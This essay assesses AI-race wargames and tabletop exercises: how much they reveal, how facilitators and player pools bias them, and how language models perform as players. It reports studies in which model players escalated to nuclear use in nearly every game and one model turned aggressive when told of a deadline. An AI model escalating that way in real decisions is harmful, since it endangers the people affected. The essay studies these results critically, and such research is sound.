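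Other exercises have involved many more people. *It is time to start war gaming for AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes an account of five exercises, unrelated to AI, about how authoritarian parts of Donald Trump's agenda might play out if he won office. The 175 participants included Republicans, Democrats and independents, among them former governors, business executives, labour and faith leaders, and grassroots activists. They played officials, the military, Congress, the courts, the news media and parts of civil society.

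That is an average of 35 people per exercise. In a three-hour session, each would have about five minutes to speak if they took turns, so organisers hear a wider range of views but have less time to develop any of them. The participants are chosen for their experience, so they are not a sample of the public. RAND's European sessions used 15 to 20 people to play a single cabinet, while the Warsaw game used 19 to play several governments, the AI companies and most of the food industry. The European format allows more disagreement within a government, but nobody plays the voters.

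## How much an exercise can show about real behaviour

Suppose that in several exercises, a government that is losing the race attacks the leader's data centres. Someone could conclude that such an attack is possible, that players tend to order one, that a real government would order one, or that playing changed how the participants think about the race. Each of these conclusions needs different evidence, though they are easy to confuse.

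A single game can show that an attack on a data centre is worth considering, as long as somebody who understands data centres checks that it would work, since the facilitator may have allowed an unrealistic attack to succeed. To show that players tend to attack, organisers need many games, run by different people with different groups, and a record of the games in which nobody attacked. To draw conclusions about real governments, they need evidence from outside the game, such as how governments behaved in comparable crises or whether earlier predictions from games came true. To find out whether playing changed people, organisers have to question them before and after the game and compare them with similar people who didn't play.

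Scholars of wargaming make fairly modest claims about what games are for. A 2020 review by Bartels, as summarised by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, sorts policy games by purpose. Organisers can use them to bring out experts' mental models of a problem, compare decisions under different conditions, look for new options, or judge players' decisions against a standard. Forecasting what a government will do isn't among these purposes. Gruetzemacher's team designed Intelligence Rising mainly for teaching, though they also consider it useful for exploring plausible futures.

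### What would never occur to one author

The economist Thomas Schelling made the best case that games can reveal possibilities. In "The Role of War Games and Exercises", a 1987 essay quoted by the blog Conversable Economist (2020), he argued that games can produce insights ordinary analysis can't because nobody, however rigorous or imaginative, can "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him". He called this an impossibility theorem. He granted that games also motivate people and let them try out policies they wouldn't yet want to propose seriously, but he didn't think these benefits explained the insights.

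An opponent in a game can make a move the author hadn't thought of, but a colleague who reads the draft can also suggest one. Schelling's theorem is therefore an argument for involving other people, and only partly an argument for playing a game with them. A game gives people more reason to keep looking for such moves, because an opponent who is losing has to find a way around the author's plan, while a reviewer can stop after noting a few problems.

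A group can also fail to think of a move. If each of 12 players has an independent 10% chance of thinking of it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%, compared with 10% for a lone author. But if the players have all read the same things, so that either all of them think of the move or none does, the chance stays at 10%. The theorem therefore supports using groups with varied backgrounds much more strongly than using large groups.

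Schelling also thought that governments sometimes communicate better by acting than by talking. His example was the blockade of Cuba in 1962, when President Kennedy said of the Soviet leader Khrushchev, "He has to see you move." In an exercise, a player who sees a rival move its ships or pause a training run has to guess what it means. Someone writing a nearcast knows what every signal means, and can easily forget that the characters who see it don't.

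A game called The Endgame produced the sort of surprise Schelling had in mind. D. Scott Phoenix designed it as a megagame, a game for dozens of people in many teams, and about 40 people tested it in Berkeley. According to *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, a post by a game designer who attended, the three players representing "The Public" spent two rounds grumbling and being anxious, then launched some sort of coup against the US government. The game ended before anyone settled whether the coup succeeded.

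The coup was a useful suggestion, because a writer focused on companies and governments might never have considered an uprising. But it is hardly evidence of how the public would behave, since the three people who started one had nothing else to do.

### What repetition can establish

Running more games gives better evidence of what players tend to do, and the improvement can be roughly calculated. Suppose a pattern appears in a share p of all games of a certain kind. The chance of seeing it in all of four independent games is p⁴, which is below 5% when p is below 0.05^(1/4), or about 47%. So when all four Robot Insurgency groups raised a point, statistics alone could support only the conclusion, at the usual 95% confidence, that at least about 47% of such groups would raise it.

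No team held back a final technology because of imminent safety concerns in any of the 43 Intelligence Rising games. If the games were independent, we can be 95% confident that the same would be true of at least 93% of such games (0.05^(1/43) ≈ 0.93).

The 43 games weren't independent, because three people ran all of them. The standard correction for grouped data divides the number of games by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of games per facilitator and ρ is the correlation between games with the same facilitator. If m is about 14.3 and ρ is 0.2, a figure chosen for illustration, the 43 games count as about 12 independent ones, and the lower bound drops from 93% to about 77%.

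On these assumptions, three facilitators could not produce the equivalent of more than 15 independent games (3 divided by 0.2), even if they ran thousands. If ten facilitators split the same 43 games, they would produce the equivalent of about 26 independent games and raise the bound to 89%. Recruiting new facilitators is therefore a better use of effort than asking the existing ones to run more games.

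All these bounds make the exercises look more informative than they are, because they treat the games as a random sample when the groups chose to play. The bounds also apply only to other games, not to real behaviour. A pattern that appeared in every exercise ever held could still come from something that all exercises have in common, such as ending the same day.

### Rulings that depend on the facilitator

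In The Endgame, players could declare that they were releasing a model or attacking another country's networks, and the game master decided what happened. Nothing limited how much a team could attempt in one turn. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* proposes limiting teams through five resources: chip fabrication, infrastructure, computing power, talent and capital. A company that spends its capital on a data centre then can't also buy a chip factory, even if the game master would otherwise allow it.

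Fixed resources make rulings more consistent between games, but somebody still has to judge how much talent it takes to train a model and whether an unusual plan succeeds. One person played an AI Futures Project exercise that lasted more than six hours and another AI game that lasted an hour and a half, and felt they had learned about as much from each. In both, they wished they could trust the simulation to respond accurately to creative strategies, instead of relying on quick decisions by a busy game master.

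Military wargamers sometimes appoint a "white cell", one or more people whose only job is to adjudicate. An AI exercise could have two adjudicators rule separately on every contested action, then compare their rulings. If they agreed on 18 of 20, readers could worry less that the outcome depended on who adjudicated. Where they disagreed, the organisers could replay the game from that point with the other ruling. This would be slow, but it would show which disputed rulings the ending depended on.

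Two adjudicators can still make the same mistake, so the 2022 objection that AI games lack the grounding of military ones applies here. The person who raised it thought that running many scenarios under different assumptions might help, but that designing them to produce anything useful would be very hard.

Military games differ less from AGI games when they include future weapons. In one game for military students, teams received $200 billion each to invest in about 75 possible advantages. The American team spent a huge amount on a failed attempt to develop quantum computing, because success would have brought massive benefits in the game. A reader of the account asked why the benefits were so large, since the known quantum algorithms didn't seem to justify them. The designers had to make up the effects of a quantum computer because, unlike the range of a missile, they couldn't be looked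 up. The designer of an AGI game has to do this for the game's most important technology, so it seems especially important to try several versions of its effects.

### Who plays, and who can find out what they did

At least 39 of the 43 Intelligence Rising games included someone who worked, or was training to work, on AI development or governance. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this made the games more realistic, and it probably did for the moves that depend on technical knowledge. But it also means the players had thought about AI risk much more than most presidents have.

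*Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* is hesitant to include safety non-profits as a team, because it expects many players to come from AI safety and those on the team would more or less be playing themselves. It also doubts that the chip manufacturer TSMC would be interesting to play. Phoenix had already dropped the European Union after its players found little to do. These decisions are sensible for a game that people have to enjoy, but they remove actors who influence events mainly by carrying on as normal.

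To compensate for a narrow pool of players, organisers could give the same scenario to safety researchers, officials and business people and see which patterns hold across the groups. Another remedy is random assignment, which Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) used in *Human vs. Machine*. In their game, 214 national security experts in 48 teams responded to a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The researchers randomly varied what teams heard about the accuracy of a new AI weapon, the training of its crew, and whether China was trying to escalate. Only the information about China's behaviour measurably affected what the teams did.

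All the teams came from the same pool of experts, so the difference between those facing an escalating China and the rest can't be due to the pool. The organisers of an AI exercise could tell a randomly chosen half of the groups that the rival is two months behind, and tell the other half that it is a year behind. Even if every player were unusually worried about AI, the organisers would learn whether a closer rival made the players less careful.

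Confidentiality makes such comparisons harder for outsiders to check. Officials speak more freely if nobody can quote them, but readers then can't tell whether a surprising decision came from a general or a student. Lamparth and colleagues published their data and code, except for information that would violate players' privacy. Organisers of AI exercises could similarly publish each role's actions and the facilitator's rulings without naming anyone. In a small session with well-known officials, a role and a date might still identify someone, so the organisers would have to pool records from several sessions or wait a few years before publishing.

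### Prizes, endings and low stakes

Organisers also have to decide whether anybody can win. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* considers giving each team its own precise victory conditions, with everyone losing if the AI achieves its aims, or having no victory conditions and seeing what happens. The designer finds the second option more scientific but less satisfying to play, and leans towards having some way to win.

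A laboratory experiment shows how much may depend on this choice. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put about 340 people in pairs, and each person chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The player ahead at the end won a prize of 100, or the two split it if they were tied. The winner then risked losing everything. The probability of that loss was the share of their choices that had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

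Before the experiment, the researchers registered a prediction that people would choose unsafe development less often when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%. They found no significant difference. People's general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either.

In exploratory analyses, the clearest predictor of an unsafe choice was that the other player had just made one. This multiplied the odds by about 1.8 or 1.9, which would raise a 50% chance to roughly 65%. Players who had fallen behind also chose unsafe development more often than those who were ahead, although this effect was less consistent across the statistical models. The researchers looked for these patterns after their main predictions had failed, so the patterns should be tested again with new players.

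The payoffs help to explain why a high maximum risk didn't deter people. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always choose safely each get 9 from the rounds and half the prize, for a total of 59. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice, that player finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize, for a total of 110.4. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, the chance of losing that total is 10%, so its expected value is about 99.

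The prize may therefore explain much of the fear of falling behind. In a real race, the company in second place might earn nearly as much as the leader, or it might go out of business. Organisers could test the prize's effect by running the same game with a prize of 100 for the leader, then with 60 for the leader and 40 for the other player. If falling behind stops mattering in the second version, applying the original result to a real race would require an estimate of what second place is worth.

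The experiment also deals with the problem of players starting a war on the last turn. The race had a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth onwards, so players never knew which round was the last. A facilitator could do the same by rolling a die after every late turn.

However, a hidden ending doesn't make a simulated war frightening. Paying players for good results might make them concentrate, but organisers can't afford a payment that matches the stakes of losing a city or an election. They could instead ask players to defend their decisions afterwards to colleagues whose opinion they care about. This would probably make players more careful, but also less willing to try the odd ideas that Schelling valued games for. Low stakes make it easier to discover possible moves but harder to learn how often people would make them, so the two aims may need separate sessions.

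### Whether playing changes people's minds

In the early turns of Intelligence Rising, players mostly worried about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms, especially in games held before ChatGPT's release. They usually moved on to catastrophic risks later. Gruetzemacher and colleagues take this as a sign that the game widens players' perspectives. But the game introduces more dangerous technology in the later turns, so players would have had to discuss catastrophes even if their real opinions hadn't changed.

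The facilitators also say that many players became humbler about planning after watching players with other aims frustrate their plans. Role-play in particular could plausibly have this effect, and a fairly simple trial could test it. The organisers would invite twice as many people as they needed, then randomly assign half to play and half to spend the afternoon reading and discussing a written scenario. A month later, they would ask both groups the same questions.

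Such a trial need not be very large. Suppose the organisers ask people for the chance that their preferred AI policy would work as intended, the answers have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, and a difference of 10 points would be worth detecting. A standard rule of thumb gives 16 × (25/10)² = 100 people in each group. At ten players per game, 100 people would fill ten games, but somewhat more would be needed because people in the same game influence each other. Intelligence Rising ran four times as many games in under four years.

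### Language models in the players' seats

Language models can play in place of people, who are expensive and get tired, and the same game can then run thousands of times overnight. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the US military tried replacing human players with computer models long before language models existed. Play became more "rational", and nuclear weapons were used more often.

Lamparth and colleagues gave their Taiwan game to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and asked each to simulate whole teams of six experts. They ran 80 games for each version of the instructions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions at rates that weren't statistically significantly different from the human teams' rates. The figure was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models were no closer to the experts. Even the figure of 16 may overstate the similarity, because with only 48 human teams,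 quite large differences can fail to reach significance.

The simulated discussions were a worse sign, because the imaginary experts hardly engaged with each other and kept up what the researchers call a "farcical harmony". It also made no significant difference whether the instructions described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. Much of what the earlier exercises revealed came from disagreements between human players, which a simulation like this leaves out.

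Those models are now old, but newer ones don't reliably behave like people either. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, early 2026) compared six models with groups of MBA students in four simulations, about the Arctic, the Middle East, Taiwan and an American wildfire. Each group played a country or an organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action per round from short lists. The models made the same choice as the students between 25% and 54% of the time in the first round, and between 16% and 33% in the second.

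The lists had three to six options, so a player choosing at random would match the students between 17% and 33% of the time. The models' agreement in the second round was therefore about what chance would produce. Some of the decline may be because the wildfire simulation, where models and students agreed most, had only one round. It accounts for 18 of the 63 first-round decisions. If Gemini, the closest model, matched the students on all 18, it matched them on 16 of the other 45, compared with 15 of 45 in the second round. The true decline is probably between this extreme case and the published figures.

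Agreement with MBA students is also a low standard, since nobody knows how well the students would have matched a real government.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model chose to give way or withdraw. Real leaders have not used nuclear weapons since 1945, although Payne notes that luck may partly explain the 80 years without a nuclear war between great powers.

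The design pushed the models in this direction to some extent. One briefing told the attacker that the opportunity might not come again, and Claude Sonnet 4 cited this as a reason to press its advantage. A rule for accidents sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more violent one. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because the accident rule escalated a less violent choice. Payne had no human players for comparison, and argues that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning.

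The most worrying result for anyone who wants to use models in exercises is that a deadline can change how a model behaves. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a time limit and lost all of them to the other models. When the scenario set a deadline, it escalated sharply and won 75% of those games. Every exercise ends at some point, so an organiser could make the same model look restrained or aggressive by choosing whether to tell it when the session ends.

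Behaviour also depended a great deal on which model was playing. In a scenario about a threatened alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while Claude and Gemini reached a strategic nuclear threat within 16 turns. If players with the same incentives can behave this differently, giving a role the right incentives isn't enough to make its behaviour realistic.

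The most direct comparison between models and people uses the race that Fernández Domingos and Han designed. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven models play it and looked at 60 sequences of choices from each. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time, while the models' averages ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

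GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, at 54%, but for exercise organisers the variety of behaviour matters more. The researchers used a clustering program to group similar sequences into 11 common patterns. Human players produced all 11, while every sequence from Claude Opus 5 that the program analysed fell into two of them, both starting with a safe choice by each side. If an organiser filled every seat with that model, most of the ways people play this game would never come up.

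Pham and colleagues also checked whether a model understood the rules. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model that wasn't among the seven in the main comparison, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a choice would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. Its moves still looked normal, so an organiser who read only the transcripts would not have noticed the problem. Larger models may well do better.

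Machine players can repeat an exercise many times, but the games will mostly reflect the same players' tendencies. In the earlier calculation, games run by a single facilitator, with a correlation of 0.2 between them, can never amount to more than five independent games. Putting a single model in every seat is probably worse, because its games have more in common than those one facilitator runs with changing groups of people. Mixing models helps less than one might hope. In the crisis simulations that Solopova and colleagues studied, agreement was slightly higher among the models alone than among the models and students together.

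Models are more useful for tasks that don't require them to behave like people. If a rule lets one side win every time, a thousand automated games would quickly reveal it. They might also turn up moves the designers never thought of. One game is enough for that, because a person can check whether the move makes sense.

A language model's play is more informative in the AI's role than in any other, because its behaviour there is at least direct evidence about one AI system, whereas a model playing a president is imitating somebody else. It still wouldn't be the superintelligence that the later turns require. A commenter on the megagame post suggested letting an online crowd play the AI together, since many people can think through more options in half an hour than one person can.

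### Checking games against later events

The conclusion that real actors would behave like the players is the hardest to support. The best test is to wait and compare a prediction from the games with what real actors do. The test is fair only if someone published the prediction beforehand, in terms specific enough to turn out wrong. Otherwise, someone could look through the many incidents in 43 games and easily find one that resembles almost anything in the news.

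Gruetzemacher and colleagues compare Intelligence Rising with events up to 2024, and are frank about what they missed.

| What happened | How the game treated it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Very fast progress in AI | Built into the technology tree in 2020, at a pace the designers thought too fast | Anticipated, but not as a forecast |
| A boom in AI products | Included in general terms | Partly anticipated |
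| The sudden popularity of ChatGPT | Nothing specific | Missed |
| Start-ups producing the most innovative AI | Appeared only as outside shocks | Missed |
| The rise of firms promoting open models, such as Mistral and Meta | Hard to represent with the chosen teams | Missed |

Every row in this table results from the designers' choices, because they set both the pace of progress and the cast. The comparison therefore tests the designers and provides almost no evidence about whether players behave like real executives and presidents.

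Some of their published conclusions do concern behaviour and can be tested against events. They wrote that no cyberattack had yet shocked the world as the launch of Sputnik did. They also named the failure to secure AI systems against theft as one of the most likely triggers of a war late in a race. Players stole model weights all the time, but a real theft would only weakly support the games, because nearly everyone else expected thefts too. If an event seemed 90% likely based on the games and 80% likely to analysts who had never played, its occurrence would favour the games by a factor of only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. If those figures were 60% and 15%, the factor would be 4.

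Whether a real event contradicts the games' findings depends on the conditions as well as the event itself. It would be evidence against them if an agreement held when one side was about to win, or if a leading company waited while a close rival caught up. A company that pauses training after an accident doesn't contradict the finding that no team held back a final technology for safety, because some teams in the games also paused, but only at earlier stages. A promise by governments or companies to cooperate doesn't show that the games were too pessimistic about cooperation, because in the games where cooperation collapsed, the players had often made an agreement first.

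Organisers could collect better evidence with very little effort. At the end of each session, they could ask every player for the probability of 20 specific events in the next year, put the same questions to people who had only read the briefing, and publish both sets of answers before the year began. A common way to score such forecasts is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that occurs and 0 for one that doesn't, so lower scores are better. If players gave an event 70%, readers gave it 40%, and it happened, the players would score 0.09 and the readers 0.36. One event is weak evidence, but average scores over a few years of sessions would show whether taking part in an exercise helps people predict what governments and companies do.
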